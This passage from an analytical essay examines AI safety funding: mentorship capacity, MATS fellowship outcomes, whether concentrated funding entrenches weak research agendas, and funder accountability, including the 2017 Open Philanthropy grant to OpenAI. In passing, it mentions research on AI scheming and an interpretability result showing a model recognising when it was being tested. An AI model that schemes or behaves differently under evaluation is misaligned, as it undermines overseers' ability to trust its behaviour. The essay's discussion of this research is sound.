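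Hobbhahn concluded that the field needed more organisations to employ these people. He guessed that there were between two and 20 times as many suitable people as places. The lower figure covers people who could contribute within a month of starting, and the higher one covers people who could contribute within six months with decent mentorship. The higher figure therefore depends on supervision that critics say is scarce.

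He responded to that objection by pointing out that every senior researcher was once junior. He thought many fairly junior people would make good mentors because they had managed people elsewhere or had good research instincts. He added that a new team didn't need its own agenda straight away and could spend a year replicating or extending other people's work. He suggested that funders offer groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 each for about a year.

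Hobbhahn thought that little would be lost if an organisation failed, because many of the people involved would otherwise have had no job in the field and could later join another organisation. This is convincing for newcomers but less so for founders, because a research lead who spends two years on a failed organisation could have supervised several people at an existing one.

However, he observed that the people with the most leadership experience usually go to large AI companies and rarely start organisations. If so, new organisations draw mostly on people who weren't supervising anyone, and they increase the supervision available. The critics' argument applies better to an established lead who leaves a nonprofit where newcomers depend on them.

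### What has changed since 2023

Hobbhahn estimated that 100 to 500 people were working full-time on alignment and wanted that number to grow tenfold every two years. Less than three years later, in 2026, Marcus Abramovitch estimated that 1,400 people worked in AI safety. That is three to 14 times Hobbhahn's figure, while the growth rate Hobbhahn wanted would have produced a roughly twentyfold increase. The comparison is loose because safety is a broader category than alignment.

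Apollo Research has grown, and FAR.AI and Resolution have the money to hire, so larger organisations also offer more jobs. Lack of funding now explains unused talent less well than it did when Hobbhahn wrote.

Competition for places is still intense. MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of admissions to a large AI safety fellowship, counted about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers for summer 2026. Many of the rejected applicants may have been unsuited to research, so these numbers don't measure how much talent goes unused.

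If leads give engineering work to AI agents instead of newcomers, research may speed up, but the field may train fewer future leads. A newcomer working alone can use agents too, but the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were worst at the things beginners need help with, such as choosing an approach and knowing when to start again.

### Independents and very small groups

In the comments on the essay *Consider giving money to people, not projects*, one person raised the common belief that most people do worse alignment research when they work independently. Another disagreed, saying that most of the best work seemed to come from independent researchers and very small organisations, such as Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, which were then teams of three or four people.

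The second commenter accepted that many independent researchers make no progress and that organisations get more reliable output from the people they hire, but considered a large fraction of that output harmful. When people at AI companies stop making progress on hard safety problems, they may drift into engineering that makes AI more capable, and academics may start to chase prestige.

The two beliefs are compatible if returns are heavy-tailed. Suppose that 95 out of 100 independents produce nothing and the other five produce 40 units each, while 100 employees produce 1.5 units each. The typical independent does much worse than the typical employee, yet the independents average 2 units and do all the best work. A funder that wants the most total output should back the independents if it can tolerate many failures.

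The reply included no data, and its examples, Redwood and the Alignment Research Center, were small teams with experienced leaders. Their success is a reason to let strong leads work in small groups, but it is weak evidence about how newcomers do with nobody to learn from.

Another participant in the discussion had given thousands of dollars at a time to friends doing important work. Most of them later won large grants or contracts, always after years of developing their projects. The donor already knew these people well and chose them for their ability, so their success doesn't show how an unknown applicant would do.

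Researchers who are funded individually don't have to work in isolation. One commenter compared individual funding to a university, where a researcher can win a personal grant and still have colleagues. John Wentworth worked independently on his alignment agenda and supervised many fellows in an early round of MATS. A funder could make an individual's grant conditional on a lead agreeing to supervise them, though the lead would still have to find the time.

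Nate Soares, who has led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety nonprofit, gave a different reason for keeping researchers apart. He argued that alignment researchers with their own visions don't combine well. He had tried several ways to get multiple people capable of leading research to lead in the same direction and finish much sooner, and all of them failed.

One critic replied that Soares had set the bar too high. Soares says researchers "stack" if four times as many people finish in about a quarter of the time, but the critic objected that hardly any complicated project speeds up that much. The critic also thought that a good researcher should expect to fail repeatedly at managing other researchers, since management is a separate skill, so Soares's failures are fairly weak evidence that nobody could do it.

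Even if Soares is right about combining leads, newcomers are different because they usually don't have a vision of their own yet and can work on someone else's. Ten leads with incompatible ideas could each supervise six people in the same building and share an accountant without ever agreeing on a research direction. Soares gives funders a reason to support several agendas, but not necessarily to pay for a separate organisation for each.

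### Sharing mentors through MATS

At MATS, originally the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, newcomers spend about twelve weeks as fellows, learning from mentors who keep their jobs at AI companies, nonprofits and government institutes. MATS handles recruitment, housing and much of the administration, so a mentor can supervise a fellow without founding or running an organisation.

MATS began small, with five fellows in its first cohort and no permanent full-time staff. Its forerunner was a side project of students affiliated with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative when Coefficient Giving first funded it. Hazell quotes Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, who dates that first grant, of $250,000, to 2019. The date is uncertain, because the only earlier support listed on Open Philanthropy's page for three later grants, worth $195,000 in total, is from May 2021.

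According to Berger, by 2026 MATS was running several cohorts a year of around 100 fellows each and admitting 4% to 7% of applicants. The offer rate for summer 2026 was about 5.5%. MATS says a typical cohort has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors.

Despite talk of a mentor bottleneck, MATS was limited more by its own capacity than by the number of willing mentors in winter 2024–25. *MATS mentor selection*, by Filan and Kidd, reports that 87 people applied to be mentors and wanted 223 fellows in total, while MATS expected to accept only 80 fellows.

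Willing mentors aren't necessarily good ones. Twelve outside advisers rated the mentors who applied, and MATS generally accepted those who scored at least 7 out of 10, plus some who scored between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research. Some of the 223 requested places would therefore have been with mentors the advisers rated poorly. Supervising a fellow for twelve weeks is also a much smaller commitment than employing someone for years. Still, the figures support Hobbhahn's view that the field had more potential mentors than it was using.

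MATS also reduces the time each fellow needs from a mentor. *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns* describes support staff who help fellows one-to-one with planning and problems that have stalled their research. These staff don't evaluate the fellows, so fellows may tell them about difficulties they would hide from a mentor. In the earlier example, if such staff took over one of each newcomer's three weekly hours, the large organisation's leads could supervise 84 newcomers instead of 56.

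This kind of support is expensive. MATS says its winter 2027 programme offers a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 for computing, and free housing and food. The stipend and computing alone come to $43,200, about the same as the LTFF's average grant over its lifetime. An LTFF grantee could often make that money last six months or more.

Fellows also get a community of peers. MATS's *Summer 2022* page describes a shared office and reports that, years later, alumni considered peer connections the most important benefit. Some mentors work with their fellows remotely, so MATS could compare remote fellows with those in its offices, allowing for differences between mentors, but it doesn't appear to have published such a comparison.

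MATS fellows need an employer or a grant when the programme ends. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that lack of mentorship and lack of collaborators were among the obstacles to a safety career that shrank most during the programme, while lack of funding became a bigger obstacle. MATS can give many newcomers a start, but somebody else has to supervise them for the years it takes to become a lead.

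Some MATS alumni solve this problem by founding organisations. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports that around 10% had co-founded AI safety startups, including Apollo Research and Timaeus. It quotes Hobbhahn, an alumnus and mentor, as saying Apollo almost certainly wouldn't have happened without MATS. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd of MATS argues that the field's low regard for founders slows the growth of research organisations, though he acknowledges a conflict of interest because he is a founder himself.

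One critic of *AI safety undervalues founders* observed that the founders of the best organisations also wrote a lot and developed their own understanding of the problems. If so, good founders and good research leads tend to be the same people, which strengthens the case for giving them administrative help.

### Comparing fellows with other applicants

MATS's best-known result is that most of its alumni stay in the field. Berger cites its report that over 80% work full-time in AI safety and security. In its announcement of the summer 2026 programme, MATS gave a figure of 80% for people who graduated before 2025. By late 2026, its website gave 75% for those who graduated before 2026. The figure might have fallen because the newest graduates had had less time to find jobs.

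All of these figures come from MATS itself, and its surveys miss many people. Longterm Wiki summarises an earlier survey in which 78% of 72 alumni were working on alignment, with a response rate of 46%. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the non-respondents worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did. It is probably well inside that range, but alumni who left the field had less reason to reply.

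Even an accurate figure wouldn't show what MATS caused, because the program accepts only about one applicant in twenty, and people who apply already want to work in AI safety. In one survey of fellows, half said that without MATS they might have done independent research over the summer, and 41% said they might have worked at a technology company. Some fellows would surely have found safety jobs anyway.

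The natural comparison group for MATS fellows is applicants who narrowly missed out. In the summer of 2026, MATS put about 63 people on a waiting list. Suppose that two years later 80% of the fellows and 60% of the waitlisted applicants work in AI safety. If the two groups were otherwise alike, admission would have raised the share working in AI safety by roughly 20 percentage points. With groups of this size, a 20-point difference would be unlikely to arise by chance, but a 10-point difference easily could.

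Applicants just above and just below the MATS cut-off might be fairly similar, since application data explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. When following up, MATS would have to group everyone by the result of their first application, because applicants often reapply and some get in later.

A difference in employment could still overstate the benefit to the field. In a voluntary survey of 123 alumni, 32 named greater skill as a way MATS had helped them, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Greater skill improves a fellow's research, but a stronger CV may only help the fellow get a job that would otherwise have gone to an equally good applicant.

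A comparison with the waiting list would also measure the whole programme, including the stipend, computing, office and prestige. To isolate the value of supervision, a funder could use a lottery to give some applicants near the cut-off a place and others the same amount of money to work alone. Reviewers who didn't know which group each applicant was in could judge their research two years later.

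## How concentrated funding can keep weak research agendas alive

Defenders of small grants worry that concentrated funding can spread one research agenda through a whole field. A large funder backs an agenda, and its grantees train and hire the next researchers, who usually pick up the agenda along with the skills. Applicants see which proposals succeed and write theirs to match. After some years no funded team is working on a rival agenda, so nobody can see how the favoured one compares, and it can keep its funding even if it is weak.

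The risk of keeping weak agendas alive comes mainly from having too few funders. A single funder could create it even by making a thousand small grants, and five funders with different views could avoid it even if each backed one large institute.

### The evidence for each step

Training and hiring have the most evidence. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many of the programmes that train alignment researchers, including MATS and ARENA, rely on a tight circle of donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has hired people who used to work for Coefficient Giving and Longview. When Alex Altair was vetting applicants for his research group Dovetail, he found it much easier to take on someone he already knew than a stranger.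 The article's criticism of that circle is more credible because Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, a publication about AI.

These ties don't show that trainees adopt their funder's opinions about research. MATS fellows learn from mentors at many employers, and MATS has accepted some lower-rated mentors to widen the range of research. But whatever agenda people learn can be hard to leave. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* says it is hard in practice to move scientists from one method to another, and therefore stresses planning in training and recruitment. A funder can redirect its money within a year, but a researcher who has spent five years on one method may need several more to become as good at another.

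The evidence that applicants shape their plans to suit a funder is anecdotal. Jack Lewars, who advises major donors, wrote in 2026 that he had been in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, joked in 2024 about why academics were taking up mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a neural network computes its answers: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." An organisation that worries about a funder's reaction may still go ahead with its plan, and a researcher who changes topic to get funding may be moving to a better agenda. A fairly simple test would be to compare the same teams' proposals before and after a funder announces a new priority, but nobody seems to have done this.

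The most important step in the argument, the lack of comparison, has the weakest evidence. A team can meet every target in its agenda and still be wasting its time because a different method would have solved the problem sooner. Outside reviewers could point this out even without funded rivals, but according to Transformer, the field often publishes on its own forums instead of in peer-reviewed venues. AI professor David Krueger wrote in 2023 that some researchers had explained this to him by saying that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Some language researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability reinvent existing methods.

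If that complaint is fair, rival methods existed and the newcomers didn't look at them. Funding is only one possible reason, since newcomers to a field with ten funders could also overlook rival methods. Another possible reason is slow peer review. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in AI.

### Two Coefficient Givings

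Lewars argues that two Coefficient Givings would be better than one twice as big. He compares the current situation to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. The only employer in a town, for example, can keep wages low because workers have nowhere else to go. He is more concerned that a dominant funder decides which causes and organisations anyone evaluates at all, since smaller organisations usually follow its assessments.

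Lewars acknowledges that AI safety has other funders but says Coefficient Giving gives at least ten times as much as almost any of them. Manifund's 2025 figures roughly support this. Coefficient Giving gave about twelve times as much as SFF and seven times as much as Longview. The gap should narrow in 2026 if the OpenAI Foundation gives the $250 million that Manifund expects.

Lewars bases his argument about research agendas on funders' blind spots. Even an excellent grantmaker has biases and too little time. A funder can encourage disagreement among its staff to correct for this, but Lewars thinks that people in separate organisations disagree more usefully than the same people in one office. If Coefficient Giving were 60% confident that a proposal was bad, a second large funder could still fund it. Grantees would also depend less on a single organisation for their survival.

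Lewars accepts that the change would have drawbacks. New funders might poach experienced grantmakers from existing ones, make worse grants for a few years and sometimes pay for the same project twice. They would also have to spend some of their money on fixed costs such as management and accounting. If they hired from the same small community, they might bring in few new opinions. He thinks they could avoid this by recruiting more widely, for example among the roughly 260,000 aid professionals who recently lost their jobs.

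Lewars also has an interest in the outcome. He runs Ultra Philanthropy, an advisory for major donors, and manages a global health fund with a goal of growing from $3 million a year to at least $50 million. He discloses both conflicts and tells readers to discount his argument accordingly. Much of his experience is in global health, where the recipients and the evidence are quite different from those in AI safety.

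His argument also concerns funders, not grantees, so someone who agrees with it can still think that most AI safety teams are too small.

### Missed agendas and harmful projects

Suppose each funder wrongly rejects 40% of good agendas. If there is only one funder, those agendas get no money. If there are three and they decide independently, only 6.4% of good agendas (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) go unfunded, because an agenda misses out only when all three reject it. But if all three think alike, they reject the same agendas, and 40% still get nothing.

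Real funders are somewhere in between. If the three shared a single judgment on half of all agendas and judged the other half independently, they would miss 23%. They might share judgments because they hire from the same community, ask one another for advice, or use the same criteria. For example, if every funder wants measurable results specified in advance, they will all reject an exploratory project whose value only becomes clear once it is under way.

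Funders that share donors are also less independent than they appear. Moskovitz, for example, gives through both Coefficient Giving and SFF, although SFF's evaluators still make their own assessments.

Having several funders instead of one makes a weak agenda more likely to survive somewhere but much less likely to take over the field. Suppose each funder has a 30% chance of wrongly favouring a weak agenda. With one funder, there is a 30% chance that the agenda gets all the money. With three independent funders that each control a third of the money, this chance falls to 2.7%, but the chance that at least one of them backs the agenda rises to 66%. On average, the agenda gets 30% of the money in both cases. When it doesn't take over, other funded teams are available for comparison.

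Some safety projects could do harm, for example by publishing a method that makes AI models more dangerous or by provoking a political backlash against regulation. A project needs only one funder to go ahead. If each of three funders independently accepts 10% of harmful projects by mistake, together they let through 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, of them.

| Independent funders | Good agendas that get no money | Harmful projects that get money |
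|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% |
| 2 | 16% | 19% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 27% |
| 5 | 1% | 41% |
| 15 | almost none | 79% |

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When any one of several well-meaning people can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. If each of N people would independently and wrongly go ahead with probability p, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Random errors in judgment are enough to cause this, even if nobody is selfish or biased. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a few rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so earlier but hadn't. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

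The best number of funders depends on how much harm a bad project can do. Suppose good agendas and harmful projects are equally common, and funders have the error rates in the table. If a harmful project does as much harm as a good agenda does good, three funders are best. If it does three times as much harm, one funder is best. If it does only a tenth as much, the best number is about six.

Lewars takes the unilateralist's curse seriously but thinks it is an argument for a handful of large, professional funders rather than one. He expects fewer than fifteen organisations to reach a size comparable to Coefficient Giving's. He adds that funders who compare notes are hardly unilateralists, whereas a lone funder has no peer who could talk it out of a mistake.

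The small number of funders is less reassuring than he suggests, since fifteen independent funders would let through 79% of harmful projects. His point about funders comparing notes is stronger. Three funders who follow a majority vote would let through only 2.8% of harmful projects, fewer than one funder would alone. But they would also miss 35% of good agendas, nearly as many as one funder would. Voting on everything therefore gives up most of the benefit of having several funders.

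The funders could instead vote only on projects that might do serious harm and decide independently on the rest. For most research agendas, the worst likely outcome is wasted money. If funders could reliably tell which projects were dangerous, they would miss 6.4% of good agendas and let through 2.8% of harmful projects. The real results would be worse because funders would sometimes misclassify a project.

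Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people who can't communicate should each assume they are the most optimistic person able to act, and ask whether the project still looks good. In their example, where the values of projects and the errors in judging them both have a standard deviation of 1, someone acting alone should go ahead with any project that appears to be worth more than zero. With two people, each should require an apparent value of at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1. Funders could follow this rule without sharing confidential information, but they would need a rough idea of how many others were considering the project.

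One of the paper's remedies lets a group hand the decision to an individual member, so Lewars isn't quite right that none of them gives it to a single party. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this remedy with a rule that the tallest person decides, and they note that such a rule gives no protection against that person's own mistakes. A single funder can also make a controversial decision. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, by far the field's largest funder at the time, gave $30 million to OpenAI, a grant that some people in AI safety now regret.

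### Rival theories in science

In the 1770s nearly every chemist in Europe believed that burning materials released a substance called phlogiston, but thirty years later chemists had abandoned the theory. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) begins with this reversal and considers how scientists should divide their efforts when they don't yet know which approach will work.

Suppose ten scientists can choose between agendas A and B, only one of which can succeed. If all ten work on A, they have a 50% chance of solving the problem. If seven work on A and three on B, A has a 45% chance and B has a 20% chance, so the total chance of success rises to 65%. But if every scientist chooses the agenda that looks more likely to succeed, all ten will choose A.

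Kitcher's answer is that ambition can help. If all ten people working on A are equally likely to make the discovery, each has a 5% chance of getting the credit. The first person to switch to B might have an 8% chance. Others then have a reason to switch until seven are working on A and three on B, when each has a chance between 6% and 7%. As *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”* explains, scientists who want recognition choose neglected but plausible ideas more often than those who only want the truth.

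This works only if somebody will pay people to work on B. If the only funder supports A, the three who would have switched can't afford to. A single funder could also solve the problem by paying for seven people on A and three on B, but it would have to fund an agenda it believed would probably fail.

In Zollman's (2009) model, scientists learn from one another's results, and each tests whichever theory looks best on the evidence so far. Suppose theory A works in half of all trials and theory B works in 60%, but nobody knows this. B's first two trials will both fail 16% of the time. If everyone sees those failures and switches to A, nobody will test B again and discover the mistake. If three groups each run two trials of B without seeing the others' results, all three will give up on it only 0.4% of the time.

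His main example is research on stomach ulcers. In the 1950s a prominent study reported no bacteria in the human stomach, and most researchers stopped considering bacteria as a cause of ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later showed that a bacterium was the main cause, and they received the Nobel Prize in 2005. Historians have since re-examined how much the 1950s study was to blame, so the history may be more complicated than the model.

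Zollman found that his simulated scientists did best when they had access to less information, because some of them kept working on a theory that others had abandoned. He calls this transient diversity, because it is useful only until the evidence is good enough for the community to drop the worse theory. *Better than Best* reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. Groups whose members always copied the best available solution could get stuck on a poor one, while groups whose members accepted any improvement explored more before settling.

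In these models, communities that preserve diversity explore longer, but they also take longer to agree and spend more effort on ideas that turn out to be wrong. When one theory is clearly better, almost every community finds it anyway, so keeping people apart only causes delay. Too much separation can leave a community permanently divided. If very powerful AI is only a few years away, there is less time to explore, but also less time to recover from choosing the wrong agenda.

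The models support having several funded agendas more strongly than having several funders. Individual scientists explore too little because they must give up more promising work to test an unpromising idea, while everyone benefits from the result. A large funder can correct this because it sees much of the field and can reserve part of its budget for ideas that its staff doubt. It could also hold a lottery among the proposals that pass a basic check, so that its staff's preferences matter less. It is unclear whether a funder would keep doing this year after year while its grantmakers kept seeing better-looking proposals elsewhere.

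*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines what happened in research fields after eminent life scientists died prematurely. Early deaths are useful for studying a leader's influence because they usually have nothing to do with how the field is doing.

After a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published less in the field, while scientists who had never worked with the star published more. The working-paper version of *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* puts the outsiders' increase at 8% on average. The outsiders' papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders seem reluctant to challenge a field's leader while the leader is alive.

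This is the best evidence that a dominant agenda can keep good rivals out, but the 8% increase is modest and doesn't show that the stars' own agendas were weak. The stars were also leading scientists, not funders. Azoulay and colleagues found that intellectual, social and resource barriers all kept outsiders away, and that outsiders entered only the subfields less hostile to their ideas. A second funder might have removed the resource barrier but would have done less about a field's unwillingness to accept work from outsiders.

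### Independent teams inside a large organisation

Some people defend small nonprofits by arguing that more organisations bring more diverse projects. Gooen (2023), in *Downsides of Small Organizations in EA*, replies that a large organisation can also give its teams a lot of independence, as many corporate research divisions do. He mentions Convergent Research, which runs "Focused Research Organizations" as largely independent projects and handles their legal and operational work.

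Gooen would find the wish for many organisations easier to understand if their funders were more diverse. If twenty nonprofits depend on the same grantmaker, it can still decide which agendas survive. Twenty teams inside one institute might have at least as much freedom, and they would share one finance office.

Gooen believes that small organisations can make weak projects last longer. A large organisation can end a project and move its best people to another. A small nonprofit with one mission would have to lay off its whole staff, so its leaders are tempted to find reasons to continue. Funders seldom tell it to close. They say the project isn't a good fit and suggest it try elsewhere, and the nonprofit may go through one or two more funding rounds before it cuts staff. Some become what Gooen calls "zombies", with many of the staff gone or disheartened but enough money coming in to keep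 a reduced organisation running.

A weak agenda is more likely to survive when there are several funders, since it needs support from only one of them. That risk may be worth accepting to have a field with rival agendas. A funder could reduce the risk by telling a grantee plainly that it thinks the project should end, and why.

The weakness of Gooen's proposal is that a team stays independent only as long as the organisation's leaders allow it. In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to find ways to supervise AI systems more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders left. Researchers elsewhere continued similar work. If everyone working on the problem had been at OpenAI, the agenda might have ended with the team.

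An independent institute could protect its teams better by giving each a multi-year budget that the director can't withdraw. But this would also protect weak teams, and the institute would lose some of its ability to move people quickly, which is one of Gooen's main reasons for preferring large organisations.

### The record in AI safety

Nobody has shown that concentrated funding kept a weak AI safety agenda alive. That would require good evidence that the agenda was weak and that it would have shrunk if more funders had decided independently. A few cases are possible examples, but none meets both conditions.

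Mechanistic interpretability is the most commonly named example. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. According to a keyword search in a 2026 genealogy of AI safety's research directions, which covers 323 events since 2005, papers on interpretability rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. The genealogy lists only about $1 million in grants for the subject, and by its estimate interpretability received 37 times as much attention as this money would predict.

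The genealogy's grant total is far too low. A single Open Philanthropy grant to Timaeus, whose work is a form of interpretability, was worth $1.6 million. The total also excludes what AI companies spend on their own interpretability teams, which is probably much more. If the total were accurate, it would count strongly against Hendrycks's explanation, because grants so small could hardly have created so many papers. But since it leaves out so much funding, the genealogy can't show how much funders contributed to the agenda's growth.

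It is also unclear whether the agenda is weak. Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work, which suggests doubts at one large company. Yet Anthropic reported in May 2026 that a new interpretability method had detected when its model Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested. The method found this in 16% to 26% of benchmark transcripts but in under 1% of ordinary use. Anthropic has an interest in the success of its own research, but this is at least a practical result. The two companies' different decisions also show that no single funder controls the agenda.

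Critics have made a similar complaint about research on scheming, in which an AI model secretly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. A group of researchers quoted in Transformer warns of groupthink because a small, tight-knit community writes most of the papers. They compare the field with ape-language research 50 years ago, when scientists who hoped to find language in apes read too much into the animals' behaviour. These critics want research on scheming to continue with more rigour, and they object to the community's habits more than its funding.

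The history of agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, seems to go against the entrenchment claim, because AI safety's founding agendas faded even though one funder dominated the field. Agent foundations and other early work on theory and strategy made up 67% of the events in the genealogy for 2005 to 2013, but only 6% for 2024 to 2026. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had led work on agent foundations, turned to communications and policy in 2024.

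The drop in percentages exaggerates the decline, however. The genealogy has only nine events for the earlier period and 82, not counting grants, for the later one, so the number of events on theory and strategy fell only from about six to about five. Their share fell mainly because the rest of the field grew. The genealogy's compiler suggests that abstract theory stopped convincing donors once large language models arrived, but describes such explanations as interpretation. If that is what happened, it shows that donors can help end an agenda, but not whether they were right to do so.

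More funders don't necessarily bring more research agendas. For evaluations, which test AI models for dangerous abilities, the genealogy lists no specific grants before 2024 and about $97 million since, nearly all of it from 2024 and 2025. About two-thirds comes from Canada, Australia and the European Union, though some of these sums are announced budgets that governments will spend over several years. Evaluations may well deserve this funding, but these governments, which are independent of Coefficient Giving, still put much of their money into a subject that safety researchers and AI companies already favoured.

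The collapse of FTX in November 2022 might allow a test similar to the study of star scientists. FTX's charitable fund had made $18.7 million in named grants to AI safety that year, and losing it left the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy. If concentration matters, agendas that Open Philanthropy didn't favour should have shrunk more than others after 2022, and some of them should have looked valuable later. A more direct test would be to follow proposals that Coefficient Giving rejected and another funder supported. The share of those projects that turned out well would give a rough idea of how often the largest funder misses a good agenda.

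## Who can hold grantees and funders to account

Accountability is the ability to see what a grant produced, criticise it without losing funding, and stop it. A funder that backs a weak agenda will correct the mistake only if people can do all three. Funders need checking as much as grantees do. A philanthropic funder has no customers or voters, and its donors rarely study individual grants, so most of the checking falls to its staff, its grantees and interested outsiders.

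### Small and large grants compared

A funder can follow the results of its grants more easily when it makes fewer of them. Suppose it has 500 hours a year to check on $10 million of grants. It can spend 50 hours on each of ten $1 million grants, enough to interview the staff and have a specialist read the main papers. With 500 grants of $20,000, it has one hour for each. It could instead study a random 25 of them for 20 hours each, which would give a rough idea of how well the programme works but leave 475 grantees unexamined.

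A grantee's freedom to criticise its funder depends less on the size of the grant than on how much of the team's budget it supplies and whether anyone could replace it. Jack Lewars, who wants a second funder as large as Coefficient Giving, thinks that if a grantee's main funder left, there is often no other funder that could become its majority supporter. He has heard organisations ask what Coefficient Giving would think of their plans, and they probably ask the same question before criticising it in public. Dividing the money among 500 people doesn't make them freer to criticise if they all hope the same funder will renew their grants.

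Open complaints tend to come from people with little left to lose. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, quotes a postmortem in which the founder of Coordinal Research described the field as having "effectively one big funder". He wrote it after Coefficient Giving had declined his request for $1 million. Grantees who still need money may have similar complaints but keep them private, so public criticism is a poor guide to how dissatisfied grantees are.

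Grantees criticise AI companies. An Open Philanthropy employee once posted about 30 public examples of such criticism by its staff and grantees, although two turned out to be from journalists at a publication it had never funded. But the list was about companies, so it doesn't show that grantees feel free to criticise Open Philanthropy itself.

A small grant is easy to stop, because it runs out and usually leaves only one person looking for work. After years of large grants, both the funder and the grantee may be unable to end the relationship. The grantee has salaries and a lease that only this funder will pay for. The funder's staff have spent years advising the grantee and defending it to colleagues, so ending its funding would look like admitting a mistake.

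Suppose a funder has given an institute $40 million over four years and is considering another $10 million. The first $40 million is gone, so the funder should ask only whether the next $10 million would do more good elsewhere. But the grantmaker who recommended the earlier grants has a reputation at stake, and 60 people would lose their jobs if the funding ended. If the institute's director knows this, a threat to withdraw isn't very convincing, and the funder has less influence than its share of the budget suggests.

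### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, paid over three years at $10 million a year, shows how a funder can become attached to a grantee that doesn't need it. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) explains that the expected benefit came mainly from a partnership rather than from the money. Holden Karnofsky, then the funder's executive director, joined OpenAI's board. He and one other director were to oversee its work on safety and governance, and he planned to visit about once a week.

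OpenAI had other sources of money. Open Philanthropy wrote that it often hesitated to supply too large a share of one organisation's budget, and that it was more comfortable with its share of OpenAI's budget than with its share of some other AI grantees' budgets. OpenAI reportedly spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, a quarter of its expenses, so $10 million would have covered about a third of that year's spending. Losing the grant would have hurt OpenAI but probably not closed it, so the funder's influence had to come from the board seat.

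The funder's reputation was more at risk. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that OpenAI was giving up a seat in exchange for social backing, and that the two organisations were validating each other. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, also advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties, so readers could discount its judgment, but they had no way to act on their doubts.

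Open Philanthropy planned to review its OpenAI grant informally every year and in more depth after three years, before any renewal. It listed the questions it would consider, such as whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did. Magnuson (2022), in *Did OpenPhil ever publish their in-depth review of their three-year OpenAI grant?*, searched for a review and found none, nor any later grant to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had said it would review the grant but hadn't promised to publish the result, so it may have kept its word. No public review seems to have appeared since.

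The funder's side has said little publicly about the OpenAI grant. When Patel (2023) asked about it in the podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky replied that he didn't accept that OpenAI was a negative force, though he called the matter highly debatable, and that much of the grant's purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions. In the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, a commenter who had discussed the grant with Karnofsky said that Karnofsky had pressed OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance. The commenter wasn't sure how much more could legally be made public, and noted that it is hard to show what any one director changed.

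The same commenter was effectively certain that OpenAI would have started without the grant, and thought that with less money it would more likely have raised its next round and created its for-profit arm sooner than 2019. Another participant objected that this kind of research depends partly on luck, and that $30 million buys more attempts at the breakthrough that attracts investors. Neither had evidence that could settle the question.

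Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. According to the Wikipedia article *Holden Karnofsky*, he married Daniela Amodei in 2017 and in January 2025 joined Anthropic, which she co-founded, so the person who knows most about the grant now works for a competitor of OpenAI. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which then included a former Open Philanthropy analyst, removed chief executive Sam Altman, but he was back within days. Critics take this as proof that the board seat achieved little. One defender of the grant replied that observers at the time thought the removal might well last, so the outcome alone doesn't show that the grant was a bad bet.

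One critic wanted objective third parties to re-examine the grant and every major decision by those involved. Others objected that nobody is fully objective and that a search for culprits would make people hide what they know. They preferred a review like those used after aviation and medical accidents, which look for causes without assigning blame. This seems the better proposal, since a reviewer would need Karnofsky's cooperation and probably OpenAI's too. A $100,000 review would cost only a third of 1% of the grant.

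### Redwood Research's accounts

Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI models under control even if they are untrustworthy, is a more typical grantee that depends on one funder. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* opens with the fall in Redwood's revenue from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024 and treats it as a sign of how fragile independent safety work is. Both figures match the tax filings in ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*.

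| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $13.90M | $2.34M | $11.56M |
| 2022 | $12.05M | $12.76M | $10.85M |
| 2023 | $10.04M | $12.59M | $8.30M |
| 2024 | $0.02M | $2.92M | $6.50M |

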